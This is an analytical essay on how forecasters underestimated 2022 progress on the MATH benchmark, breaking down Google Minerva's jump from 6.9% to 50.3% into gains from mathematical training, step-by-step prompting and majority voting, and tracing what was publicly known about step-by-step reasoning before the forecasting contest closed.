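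The MMLU result also fell outside the 90% interval. When the contest began, Lifland put the best MMLU score at 49.8%, so the crowd expected a gain of about 7 points, but the actual gain was nearly 18. On MATH, the crowd expected a gain of about 6 points, and the score rose by 43. The video and CIFAR-10 results were both somewhat in the tails of the crowd's forecasts, but still within the range it had considered possible.

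Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, but that count is only weak evidence of poor calibration. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss at least two about 5% of the time. The questions were not independent, because the same general advances in language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. If one surprise about language models caused both misses, it makes more sense to count one miss in three independent chances, and well-calibrated forecasters would have at least one miss in three about 27% of the time. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence, because the result lay far from anything the crowd considered plausible.

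The CIFAR-10 result is also evidence against the view that forecasters always underestimate AI. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying, since resistance to attack is a safety property and this was the only one of the four benchmarks where progress lagged behind the forecast. But 3.8 points on a single benchmark is too little to support a broad conclusion. Lifland urged similar caution about the larger misses, noting that an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the community expected more progress than occurred.

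### If the question had resolved a day earlier

Google made its announcement on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted for that year's forecast. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the answer to the question would have been very different. Steinhardt was told the timing was a coincidence.

On June 29, the best published score was still GPT-2's 6.9%, according to Lewkowycz and colleagues, and Steinhardt also later described Minerva as raising the record from 7%. *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in a version dated June 1, 2022, gives the previous best as 8.8%, which matches PaLM's score. Either score is below the forecasters' median, so their forecasts would have looked too optimistic that day. The question would have resolved at or near the lowest value it could take, after almost a year with little or no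 recorded progress.

Drori and colleagues reported much higher scores, but none that could count as a score on MATH. They used the 90-problem test that Lewkowycz and colleagues had found hard to compare with their own results. It had 15 problems from each of six subjects, leaving out geometry, and excluded problems that needed an image or a proof. OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, wrote programs to compute the answers and solved 72.2% of the problems. For the problems Codex got wrong, the researchers added similar solved examples to the prompt and tried again, which raised the figure to 81.1%. That retry requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the higher figure isn't comparable with an ordinary test score, even on the same 90 problems. Without programs, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002 solved 25.5%, or about 23 problems. With a sample that small, its true rate could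 be from about 17% to 35%.

The Minerva paper contains a better measure of what was possible on June 29 than the published record of 6.9%. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran OpenAI's latest public model, which they call davinci-002, on MATH with the same prompt of four solved examples that they used for Minerva. It scored 19.1%, nearly three times the record, but apparently nobody had run it on the full benchmark and reported the score. The record was so low partly because few groups had tried. Judging the forecasts by the record on June 29 would have given the forecasters credit for a gap in reporting.

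The crowd's median forecast for June 30 would have been too low even without Google's largest model or majority voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva at three sizes, each with a single answer per problem and again with majority voting. The lowest of the six scores, 14.1% from the 8-billion-parameter model with a single answer, was still above the crowd's median. The other five were all above 20%, including 33.6% for the largest model without voting.

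The timing of Google's release makes no difference for the later years. If Google had waited until July 1, the 2022 forecast would have looked slightly high, but the 2023 forecast would still have been 48.6 points too low. By the first of the four resolution dates, Google's score of 50.3% was already above the crowd's medians for 2023 and 2024 and within two points of its median for 2025. The four rows of the MATH table should not count as four separate failures, since this early jump guaranteed most of them. But moving the deadline by a day, or by eleven months, would not have made the forecasts accurate as a whole.

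### Whether the forecasters or the platform were to blame

There are reasons to suspect that better forecasters with better tools would have done well. The pay was poor, and the participants may have been mainly generalists used to questions about elections and wars. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, a term for people with exceptional forecasting records, but others dispute that label. Steinhardt later wrote that these forecasters seemed either to be not very good at AI questions or to not be trying hard enough.

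Hypermind's software capped the standard deviation that a participant could enter, and the cap varied by question. Lifland wrote in 2021 that he would have made all his forecasts substantially wider if the platform had let him. Another participant recalled the cap as a massive constraint on some predictions and suspected that uninformed forecasters had guessed too low because the platform showed them current scores.

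On the 2022 MATH question, though, Lifland's own account largely rules out the cap as an explanation, because he had not reached the maximum width. He could not enter a forecast made of several components, like the two-case example above, and said he would probably have put more weight on high scores if he could. Even so, he thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, so the cap may explain part of that miss.

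Lifland was also more pessimistic than the crowd. In 2021 he doubted that MATH scores would rise as fast as the crowd projected for 2025, because the problems seemed extremely hard, and he thought Steinhardt was deferring to the crowd too much. He later called his MATH prediction quite poor. He followed AI closely, explained his reasoning in public, and ranked near the top of Metaculus overall, but he finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 standings, only slightly better than average.

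Steinhardt commissioned a second check from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record and a particular interest in AI. He paid the team about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, which it did with software that allowed any shape of distribution. Samotsvety gave roughly a 25% chance that the record in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. The Hypermind crowd had given a 50% chance of passing 52% in 2025, so its forecast was more accurate, even though Samotsvety was better paid and had better software.

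This is good evidence that low pay and clumsy software were not the main problem, but the two checks were not fully independent. Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his views and the team's may have shared sources and assumptions. Both checks also involved people with similar forecasting habits, so they can't show how a team training large language models at the time would have answered.

Lifland later thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements remained once GPT-3 had drawn so many people to language models. He also thought he had given too little weight to how quickly models had improved on earlier language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, models passed the human score within about a year and a half. After the 2022 result, the AI researcher Owain Evans gave another example. On LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage,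 the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Evans argued that, with so few models tried on MATH by mid-2021, even a score of 80% should have been given more than a 5% chance, though he admitted that this was hindsight.

The LAMBADA figures are very close to those for MATH, but a forecaster needs the whole set of comparable benchmarks, including the ones on which scores barely moved. Lifland said he hadn't seen a thorough analysis of that kind. One or two fast cases still show that a jump from 7% to 50% in a year had a precedent. That justifies a wider distribution, though they aren't enough to determine what its median should have been.

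### What researchers expected

Many accounts say that machine learning experts were even more wrong than the forecasters. The main evidence comes from Steinhardt, who wrote in August 2021 that he had expected MATH to stay hard for some time. He called the crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025 "a big update" and wrote that it "still just seems wild to me". He said he would be pretty impressed by a system that solved more than half of the problems and super-impressed by one that solved 80%. His own estimate for 2025 would have been very uncertain, but he wasn't sure that his range would have reached 50%.

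These remarks are valuable because he published them before the outcome. They show that at least one researcher who knew the benchmark in detail thought the crowd's forecast of progress was too fast, when it was in fact far too slow. He gave no median or interval, so nobody can score him alongside the crowd. He also deferred to the forecasters as soon as he saw their numbers, so by the end of August he expected faster progress than he had at first.

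Steinhardt's expectations are much weaker evidence of what researchers in general expected. After the 2022 result, he argued that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have done worse than he did, since he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. He described himself as somewhat more aggressive than the median, and some of his students said he was much more aggressive. This impression came from the people around him and may well be right, but no survey supports it. Planned Obsolescence looked for other advance predictions of MATH scores by machine-learning researchers and found none.

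The other piece of evidence is an anecdote. When the group released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt had worried about the same thing. But the remark has no date or probability, and a person could make it while still giving a 10% chance to rapid progress, which would have been a better forecast than the crowd's. People also tend to remember such comments because they turned out to be wrong. If somebody had predicted that models would solve half the problems within eighteen months, there would be less reason to repeat it in a post about how surprising the result was. Nobody knows how many people said nothing.

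Steinhardt came to trust this kind of evidence less. In 2023, he compared formal forecasts by AI experts with those of generalists. He noted that his earlier picture of expert opinion had come from hallway conversations, and that experts seemed to forecast better when they had to write down numbers and had some money at stake.

Asking about the median researcher is also a problem because one successful group is enough to raise the state of the art. Most of the field could have been sincerely pessimistic about MATH in 2021 without slowing progress on the benchmark, as long as a dozen or so people at Google did not share that view.

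## Experiments that show where the gains came from

Google researchers ran most of the useful experiments in the first half of 2022. They tested the same models before and after a change, so many of their runs differ in only one respect. Most of the largest model's gain on GSM8K came from better prompting, while on MATH, training the model on mathematical text contributed more.

### Prompting and voting on GSM8K

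Wei and colleagues gave the 540-billion-parameter PaLM the same eight example problems in two forms. It scored 17.9% on GSM8K when the examples contained only final answers, and 56.9% when they also contained a few sentences of working. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so the 39-point difference came entirely from the prompt. Having a calculator redo the model's arithmetic added less than two points, so few of the remaining errors were just arithmetic slips.

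To find out which feature of the worked solutions mattered, the researchers varied the examples they gave to LaMDA, another Google model, which has 137 billion parameters.

| What each example contained | LaMDA's score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 6.5% |
| Worked solution, then answer | 14.3% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% |
| Answer, then worked solution | 6.1% |

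LaMDA did not benefit from the dots, which test whether a model does better just by producing more text, and so doing more computation, before it answers. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, although that prompt contained the same sentences, so the model apparently has to use the steps to reach the answer. Going straight to an equation is probably too hard on problems like these. For Dean's toys, the model would have to turn the whole story into 28 − 6 × 2 − 5 × 1 + 10 without first working out what each part means.

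The exact wording mattered less. Two other people wrote their own solutions to the same examples, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with those. With a deliberately terse version, it scored 11.1%, still well above 6.5%.

Majority voting then added almost 18 points. Wang and colleagues used the same PaLM model and worked examples but sampled 40 answers per problem, which raised the score from 56.5% (their figure for a single answer) to 74.4%. Together, prompting and voting more than quadrupled PaLM's original 17.9% without further training.

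The 39-point gain from prompting overstates how much the record moved, though, because it is measured against a model that had to answer immediately. The fine-tuned GPT-3 of 2021 already wrote out its steps and scored 35%, or 55% with a verifier. PaLM's single answers beat that 55% by only two points, and most of the improvement over the record came from voting. Chain-of-thought prompting mainly showed that eight examples could produce behavior that had previously required fine-tuning on 7,500 problems.

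A fairer comparison is with the trend line Cobbe and colleagues drew through their fine-tuned models, which predicts about 37% at PaLM's size. PaLM scored 20 points higher with worked examples in its prompt. Some of that difference must come from the prompt and some from PaLM being a better model than a scaled-up GPT-3. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning PaLM on the GSM8K training set, and none of these papers includes that experiment.

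### The same prompt on different models

Worked examples did nothing for small models in 2022, and often made them worse.

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | Worked solutions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 0.4 billion | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
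| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The GPT-3 models here are later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and their sizes are Wei and colleagues' best guess.

Writing out steps only helps a model that gets most of the steps right. Small models wrote fluent solutions that made no sense, and some repeated themselves without reaching an answer. Larger models misunderstood problems less often. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter version converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8.

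Prompting and size therefore reinforce each other, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Going from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with answers only to the 540-billion one with worked solutions raises the score by 47.3 points. Size alone adds 8.3 and prompting alone adds 20.3, so

$$47.3 = 8.3 + 20.3 + 18.7.$$

The last 18.7 points appear only when both changes are present, so they count toward whichever change comes second. Prompting seems to add 39.0 points if it comes after the change in size and 20.3 if it comes before.

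Factors other than parameter count also affect a model's performance. PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained far more from worked examples than LaMDA did with 137 billion. Wang and colleagues also tested two successive OpenAI models on GSM8K with identical worked examples. Code-davinci-001 scored 14.6%, and the newer code-davinci-002 scored 60.1%. If both are 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, as Wang and colleagues write, training added 45.5 points with no change in size or prompt, which is more than prompting added to PaLM.

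By 2024, the size threshold for gains from step-by-step answers had disappeared. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared immediate answers with step-by-step ones on 14 newer models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 18.5% on GSM8K when it had to answer immediately, almost the same as PaLM 540B in 2022. With steps it scored 85.4%, nearly 30 points more than PaLM with steps. Developers had since begun training models to write out their reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference. Prompting can only draw out abilities that a model gained in training, and the gain from this kind of prompt has ranged from below zero to 67 points.

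### Taking Minerva apart

On MATH, the best evidence comes from Minerva's own paper. Lewkowycz and colleagues continued training PaLM on next-token prediction, using a new dataset with 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. About 21 billion came from scientific papers and 17.5 billion from web pages containing formulas. Programs that clean web text often strip out mathematical symbols, so the Google team wrote its own processing code to keep them. General text made up the remaining 5% of the training mixture.

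At test time, every model got the same four-example prompt. For voting, the team sampled 256 solutions per problem from the two smaller models and 64 from the largest.

| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote | Points from training | Points from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 23.2 | 15.8 |
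| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 16.7 |

The mathematical training produced the largest single gain at every model size. Voting added about 16 or 17 points to the two larger models, while going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 6.0 points without voting and 6.9 with it. The 62-billion-parameter model with voting beat a single answer from the 540-billion-parameter model by nearly 10 points, but it used roughly 30 times as much computation per problem.

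This comparison probably understates the effect of size, because the larger models got less mathematical training. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 164 billion tokens, about four passes over the mathematical text. The 62-billion model trained on 109 billion tokens, and the 540-billion model on only 26 billion, less than one full pass. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest model "highly undertrained" compared with the other two. It would probably have scored higher with as much training as the 62-billion model. The smaller number of votes matters much less, since 64 samples already give about 97% of the accuracy that voting can reach on MATH.

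The same paper also reports results for fine-tuning, the method used in 2021. Fine-tuning on the MATH training problems raised the score of PaLM with 8 billion parameters from 1.5% to 5.6%. The fine-tuned GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters had also scored 5.6% in 2021, so a newer general-purpose model of similar size did no better with the older method. Minerva 8B scored 14.1% without this fine-tuning and slightly lower with it. It seems to have learned from the broad mathematical text whatever it could have learned from the 7,500 training problems, and a good deal more.

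The approach also worked outside Google. *Llemma* (2023) describes an open model made by further training Code Llama, Meta's programming model, on a mathematical dataset called Proof-Pile-2. The new model scored higher than Code Llama on all five mathematical benchmarks in the comparison, including GSM8K and MATH.

### Why voting helped so much

Drawing many samples helps only if there is a good way to choose among them. The Minerva team compared ways of choosing with the 62-billion-parameter model, using a slightly stricter grader than in the main results. A single solution sampled with some randomness was correct 21.8% of the time, compared with 23.8% for the sample the model had assigned the highest probability and 42.0% for voting. Agreement between solutions was a much better guide to which were right than the model's probabilities.

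Voting still left many correct answers unused. It got 43.4% of the problems right, but for 84.5% of them, at least one of the 256 samples ended in the right answer. Some of those samples reached it through faulty reasoning, and the researchers estimated that the figure would still be above 68% without them.

Voting adds many more points to some models' scores than to others', but it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a similar factor. For Minerva on MATH, that factor was 2.1 at 8 billion parameters and 2.0 at the other two sizes. On GSM8K, it was between 1.8 and 2.6 for Minerva and the five models that Wang and colleagues tested. Doubling the odds adds little to a score near zero but about 17 points to a score between 33% and 50%. Wang and colleagues noted that voting helped larger models more. Much of that pattern follows from the larger models' higher starting scores.

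This pattern comes from eight models, several of them closely related, so it may not hold elsewhere. It is still useful for estimating unreported results.

### Dividing the rise from 6.9% to 50.3%

The simplest way to divide the 43.4-point rise is to follow the published scores from the old record to the new one.

| System | MATH score | Added points | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, math exercises and fine-tuning | 6.9% | | |
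| PaLM, 540 billion parameters, worked examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 1.9 | 4% |
| The same model after mathematical training (Minerva) | 33.6% | 24.8 | 57% |
| Minerva with majority voting | 50.3% | 16.7 | 38% |

On this accounting, training contributed more than half of the gain and voting more than a third. The odds rose about 13.7-fold, the product of 1.3 for the move to PaLM, 5.2 for training and 2.0 for voting. On a logarithmic scale, training accounts for 63% of that rise and voting for 27%, so training contributed the most by both measures.

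The 4% in the table combines the effect of model size with the effects of other changes. PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was given worked solutions in its prompt, but it had neither GPT-2's special training on math exercises nor its fine-tuning on MATH problems. The 1.9 points are the net effect of these changes, some of which raised the score while others lowered it. Minerva's extra mathematical training was not a new idea in 2022, since GPT-2 had already had such training. Google applied the idea to a much larger model, with different and better text.

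A small part of the rise came from the grading. The Minerva team used a program that recognizes mathematically equivalent answers, such as $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$. This added about one point to the scores of the two smaller Minerva models, and probably a similar amount to the largest.

The share of the gain credited to each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made. PaLM with 8 billion parameters, which used the same prompt and grader as Minerva, scored 1.5%. Three changes raise that to 50.3%: a larger model, mathematical training and voting. The published scores are enough to calculate the shares for three of the six possible orders.

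| Order of changes | Points from size | Points from training | Points from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, training, voting | 7.3 | 24.8 | 16.7 |
| Training, size, voting | 19.5 | 12.6 | 16.7 |
| Training, voting, size | 24.9 | 12.6 | 11.3 |

Each row adds up to 48.8 points, but the contribution of size ranges from 15% to 51%. It looks small when size comes first, because a larger PaLM without mathematical training is still bad at these problems, and large when size comes last, because the other changes have already made the extra capacity useful. None of the orders is the correct one. The first matches what Google did, since PaLM already existed when the team began training Minerva, and it shows what each new step added. The second is more useful for deciding whether to train a small model or a large one on mathematical text.

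### The runs that are missing

Calculating the gains in the other three orders requires a score for PaLM on MATH with voting but without mathematical training, which the paper doesn't give. If voting doubled PaLM's odds of a correct answer, as it did Minerva's, the 540-billion-parameter model would have gone from 8.8% to about 16%. Adding voting first would then have gained only about 7 points, and adding mathematical training next would have gained about 34.

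None of these tables has a separate row for prompting, because Lewkowycz and colleagues did not test PaLM or Minerva on MATH with final answers only. PaLM's entire score was 8.8%, so worked examples can have added at most 8.8 points. The effect on Minerva could be much larger. Tests that Sprague and colleagues ran on MATH in 2024 give a rough idea of how much writing out steps can help. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing (4.0% to 4.2%), while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion went from 13.8% to 47.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 35.2% to 73.3%. For every model they tested except Llama 2, the score without steps was between 25% and 63% of the score with steps.

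If Minerva was similar to the newer models, it would have scored between 8% and 21% by answering immediately, instead of 33.6%, so writing out steps would have added 12 to 25 points. The newer models had more training in step-by-step reasoning, so this range may not apply to Minerva, but it shows how much the 24.8 points credited to training could also depend on prompting. Training on mathematical text teaches a model to write better solutions, which is of limited use if the model has to answer immediately.

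Another missing run would continue PaLM's training on ordinary text for as many tokens as Minerva got. Without it, we can't rule out that some of Minerva's gain came from more training of any kind. This probably matters little for the largest model, because its 26 billion extra tokens were only about 3% of the 780 billion on which Google had already trained PaLM. The 8-billion-parameter model's extra training equaled a fifth of its original training, so more training of any kind could explain more of its gain.

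### Elicitation on GSM8K, training on MATH

The same mathematical training that almost quadrupled the largest PaLM's score on MATH did very little for it on GSM8K.

| PaLM and Minerva, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, final answers only in the prompt | 17.9% | not reported |
| PaLM, worked examples | 56.5% | 8.8% |
| PaLM, worked examples and voting | 74.4% | not reported |
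| Minerva, worked examples | 58.8% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, worked examples and voting | 78.5% | 50.3% |

On GSM8K, prompting and voting raised PaLM's score from 17.9% to 74.4%, and mathematical training added another 4 points. A plausible reason is that PaLM had already learned what it needed for grade-school problems from ordinary text, since they require only basic arithmetic and an understanding of everyday situations. MATH problems also require algebraic manipulation, standard techniques and formal notation, which are much rarer in ordinary text.

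Elicitation accounts for most of the GSM8K gain in the largest PaLM, but the pattern is less clear in the smaller models. Mathematical training raised the 62-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 33.0% to 52.4%, so a smaller model could achieve a good part of the gain through training.

*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) supports the view that Minerva's training was specialized. When prompted with worked examples, Minerva 540B scored 57.8% on GSM8K and PaLM scored 54.9%. U-PaLM, a version of PaLM given a small amount of different extra training, scored 58.5%, so training on mathematical text did no better on this benchmark than a change that took much less compute. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, Minerva scored 61.9%, compared with PaLM's 76.4%. Minerva also did worse than PaLM on two other tests of general reasoning.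 These scores should not have dropped if the training had simply made PaLM a better reasoner.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many times more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same gains. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K was about 9, because PaLM 62B with worked examples beat PaLM 540B without them. The margin was 12 points, so 9 is a minimum. For Minerva's training, the estimates were 5 on GSM8K and 1,700 on MATH. Including voting raised them to 6 and 1,200,000.

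The contrast between the two benchmarks is informative, but the MATH numbers are not reliable measurements. They come from extending the shallow straight line through PaLM's scores, so any substantial gain becomes an enormous multiple, as in the 2021 extrapolation to 10^35 parameters. Davidson and colleagues called some of their own estimates implausibly high.

Anyone with access to PaLM could have written the eight worked examples in an afternoon, whereas training the largest Minerva took 1,024 of Google's specialized chips for 29 days. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this was about 10% of the computation used for PaLM's original training. To anticipate the MATH result, a forecaster had to consider whether a company would use that much computation on a mathematical model, as well as whether someone would find a better prompt.

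So the common explanation that forecasters failed to foresee chain-of-thought prompting is incomplete. If Google had found both prompting and voting but had never trained Minerva, PaLM would have scored about 16% on MATH by the estimate above, close enough to the crowd's median of 12.7% for the forecast to look reasonable. OpenAI's davinci-002, which scored 19.1% with a single answer, might have reached about 32% with voting. That would have proved the forecast wrong, as Minerva did, but davinci-002 was also a product of newer training.

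Mathematical training alone might not have been enough either. If Minerva had been required to answer immediately, as GPT-3 was in 2021, its score could have been anywhere from well below the crowd's median to somewhat above 20%. To expect 50% by June 2022, a forecaster had to think it likely that one group would combine a very large model, a month of specialized training, worked examples and voting within about a year.

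## What was known about step-by-step reasoning when the forecasts were made

Written-out reasoning had a clearer public history than the other factors behind Minerva's score. GPT-3's users were getting it to do arithmetic in steps by July 2020, more than a year before the forecasting contest closed at the end of September 2021. The contest rules for MATH also allowed a system to use scratch space, meaning text in which it works on a problem before answering. But in the MATH paper's tests, using scratch space had lowered the score.

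### The test in the MATH paper

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on an equal mix of two formats. One gave the problem, the label "Final Answer" and then the answer, while the other gave the problem, the label "Full Solution" and then a complete worked solution. The researchers could then switch the trained model between answering directly and writing a solution by changing the label. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 6.9% when it answered immediately and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first.

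That is 80 fewer problems solved out of 5,000, a drop of more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The conditions differed slightly, because the program that searched for the most probable output tracked 20 candidates for short answers and 10 for full solutions, but this difference is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

The researchers hypothesized a snowballing effect, in which a mistake early in a solution derails the text that follows. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, gives a simple model of this. If a solution has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, the whole solution is right with probability $p^n$. Dean's toy-shop problem takes five calculations: the cars, the bears, their total, the money left and the final sum. A model that is 99% reliable at each step would solve it 95% of the time, compared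 with 59% for a model that is 90% reliable and 3% for one that is 50% reliable.

Writing out steps therefore helps only if $p^n$ is higher than the model's success rate when it answers immediately. If that rate is 6.9%, the break-even reliability per step is $0.069^{1/5}$, or about 59%, for a five-step problem and about 77% for a ten-step problem. These figures are rough because real errors are not independent and sometimes cancel out. They still show how telling a model to write out steps can hurt a weak model and help a strong one.

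Another experiment in the MATH paper suggests that GPT-2 was far too weak to benefit from writing out its solutions. Even when given the whole reference solution except the final answer, the 0.7-billion-parameter version got only about 40% right. If the larger version was no better at finishing a correct solution, it would have had to write solutions as good as the reference ones for about 17% of the problems just to match the 6.9% it got by answering immediately.

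The researchers wrote that the solutions in their dataset could still, in principle, teach models to use scratch space once "models no longer confuse themselves by their own generations". GPT-2 scored 6.9% after training on solutions, against 6.3% after training on answers alone, although a gap of 30 problems could easily be chance. These details come from the November 2021 revision of a paper first released in March, so contestants may have read a slightly different text.

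The obvious next test was to ask a much larger model for full solutions. GPT-3 was available, but its prompt gave only final answers and its output was limited to 20 tokens, so it could not have written one. A prompt with fewer examples would have left room for worked solutions, and Lewkowycz and colleagues later used four examples. Even so, GPT-3 would probably have scored poorly on MATH, since PaLM, three times the size of the largest GPT-3, scored only 8.8% with worked solutions in its prompt. The original GPT-3 would have needed easier problems to benefit much from writing out its working.

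### Better evidence came after the contest closed

On GSM8K, which had easier problems, the result was the opposite. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 to output the final answer without intermediate steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Their paper appeared in October 2021, within weeks after the contest closed, so no contestant could have used it.

The paper reports this comparison in a single sentence, in a passage about training verifiers. The comparison may also overstate the value of reasoning in words, because the calculator could correct any arithmetic that a model wrote out in the right format but presumably could not help a model that gave only a final answer. Even so, a fourfold difference is hard to explain by arithmetic errors alone.

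GPT-3 at 6 billion parameters is four times the size of the GPT-2 that did worse with steps, and the individual steps in GSM8K are much simpler. Training also mattered. When Wei and colleagues prompted a GPT-3 of about the same size with eight worked examples, without fine-tuning it, its GSM8K score fell slightly. Fine-tuning on 7,500 solutions had evidently made a small model reliable enough to benefit. The size at which reasoning in steps began to help therefore depended on the problems and on how the model had learned to solve them.

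The most direct study, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), appeared at the end of November 2021, two months after the contest closed. The researchers had Google's language models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". Models above a critical size learned to add numbers with up to eight digits when they used a scratchpad, but without one, even the largest model in that experiment, with a billion parameters, failed. The researchers then tried harder tasks, mostly with a 137-billion-parameter model.

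| Task | Method | Immediate answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | Few-shot prompting | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Evaluating polynomials | Fine-tuning (8 billion parameters) | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Predicting the output of short artificial programs | Few-shot prompting | 11% | 26.5% |
| Predicting the output of short artificial programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Predicting the output of programs written by people | Fine-tuning on 374 tasks | 10% | 5% |

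In the last row, the scratchpad halved the score of a model about 90 times the size of the largest GPT-2. The model had trained on too few tasks to learn to trace real programs reliably. The 26.5% score depended on a change to the grading rule, which Nye and colleagues made after looking at the outputs. The model kept storing its final result under the wrong variable name, so under the original rule it would have scored roughly zero, and the experiment could have been recorded as another negative result.

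Two members of the scratchpad team, Anders Andreassen and Aitor Lewkowycz, were the first two names on the Minerva paper seven months later. Some of the scratchpad work was probably under way inside Google while the contest was still open, but contestants could not see it.

### Earlier clues from GPT-3's users

Before the contest closed, most of the evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped came from hobbyists. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, people using GPT-3 directly or through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it, found in July 2020 that the model failed at most simple multiplication when asked outright, but could often get the answer if they set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem. That account was written later, but a paper from early 2021 cites several of the original posts, so the date does not depend on memory alone.

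One of them, Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose readers take a strong interest in AI and forecasting. Robertson used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. Through a series of questions, Robertson had it divide the task into steps, then ran two copies, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep a running total. This worked after two retries, but GPT-3 made mistakes and had trouble with large sums, and Robertson reported almost giving up several times. A reader who tried the same opening question got a useless answer, and another commenter pointed out that the human does much of the work in demonstrations like this.

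A skeptical forecaster could reasonably have dismissed all this evidence, because Robertson chose every question after seeing the previous answer, which nobody could do for 5,000 test problems, and because there was no score to compare with a baseline.

Reynolds and McDonell addressed part of that objection in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* in February 2021, months before the contest opened. They argued that a model that has to give its verdict in the first token can do only one pass of computation, without the "scratch space" a person would use. They gave the example of MMLU, later one of the contest's four benchmarks. GPT-3 barely beat random guessing on some sections, and they suspected that the format was partly responsible for the low scores.

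Their remedy, which needed no human in the conversation, was to add the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" after a question. This is very close to the prompt that Kojima made famous in 2022. But their mathematical example shows the method failing. They defined $f(x) = x \times x$ and asked for $f(f(3))$, which is 81. GPT-3 correctly wrote that $f(3)$ is 9, then concluded that the answer was 27.

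Reynolds and McDonell measured performance only on translation from French to English and did not test the prompt on a set of math problems. A GPT-3 model that they took to have 13 billion parameters scored 18.7 on a standard translation scale with OpenAI's original zero-example prompt and 33.3 with a simpler one. This was solid evidence that a bad prompt could hide a lot of ability, but it was not specific to reasoning. They also warned that a model that adds to its own prompt may drift from the task, much as GPT-2 had on MATH.

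Training models on written explanations was even older. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describes scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting as a combination of GPT-3's few-shot prompting and 2017 research on explanations. Few-shot prompting and the research on explanations were both public by mid-2020.

| Date | Public evidence | Available to contestants? |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Models learn to explain answers to word problems | Yes |
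| July 2020 | Users get GPT-3 to do arithmetic in steps | Yes, as anecdotes |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell propose a general prompt for steps | Yes, without math scores |
| March 2021 | MATH appears, with a paper reporting that steps lower GPT-2's score | Yes, perhaps in an earlier wording |
| September 2021 | The contest closes | |
| October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues report 20.6% with steps and 5.2% without | No |
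| November 2021 | Nye and colleagues publish the scratchpad results | No |

### Testing the explanations for the miss

The common explanation that people looked only at model size and held the method fixed fits the extrapolations in the two benchmark papers well, but not the crowd's forecast. On the GPT-2 trend line, the crowd's median of 12.7% for June 2022 would have required a model with about 5 × 10^13 parameters, about 300 times the size of the largest GPT-3. The median of 52% for 2025 would have required more than 10^44 parameters. Forecasters who gave those numbers must have allowed for better methods or data, even if they could not have named them.

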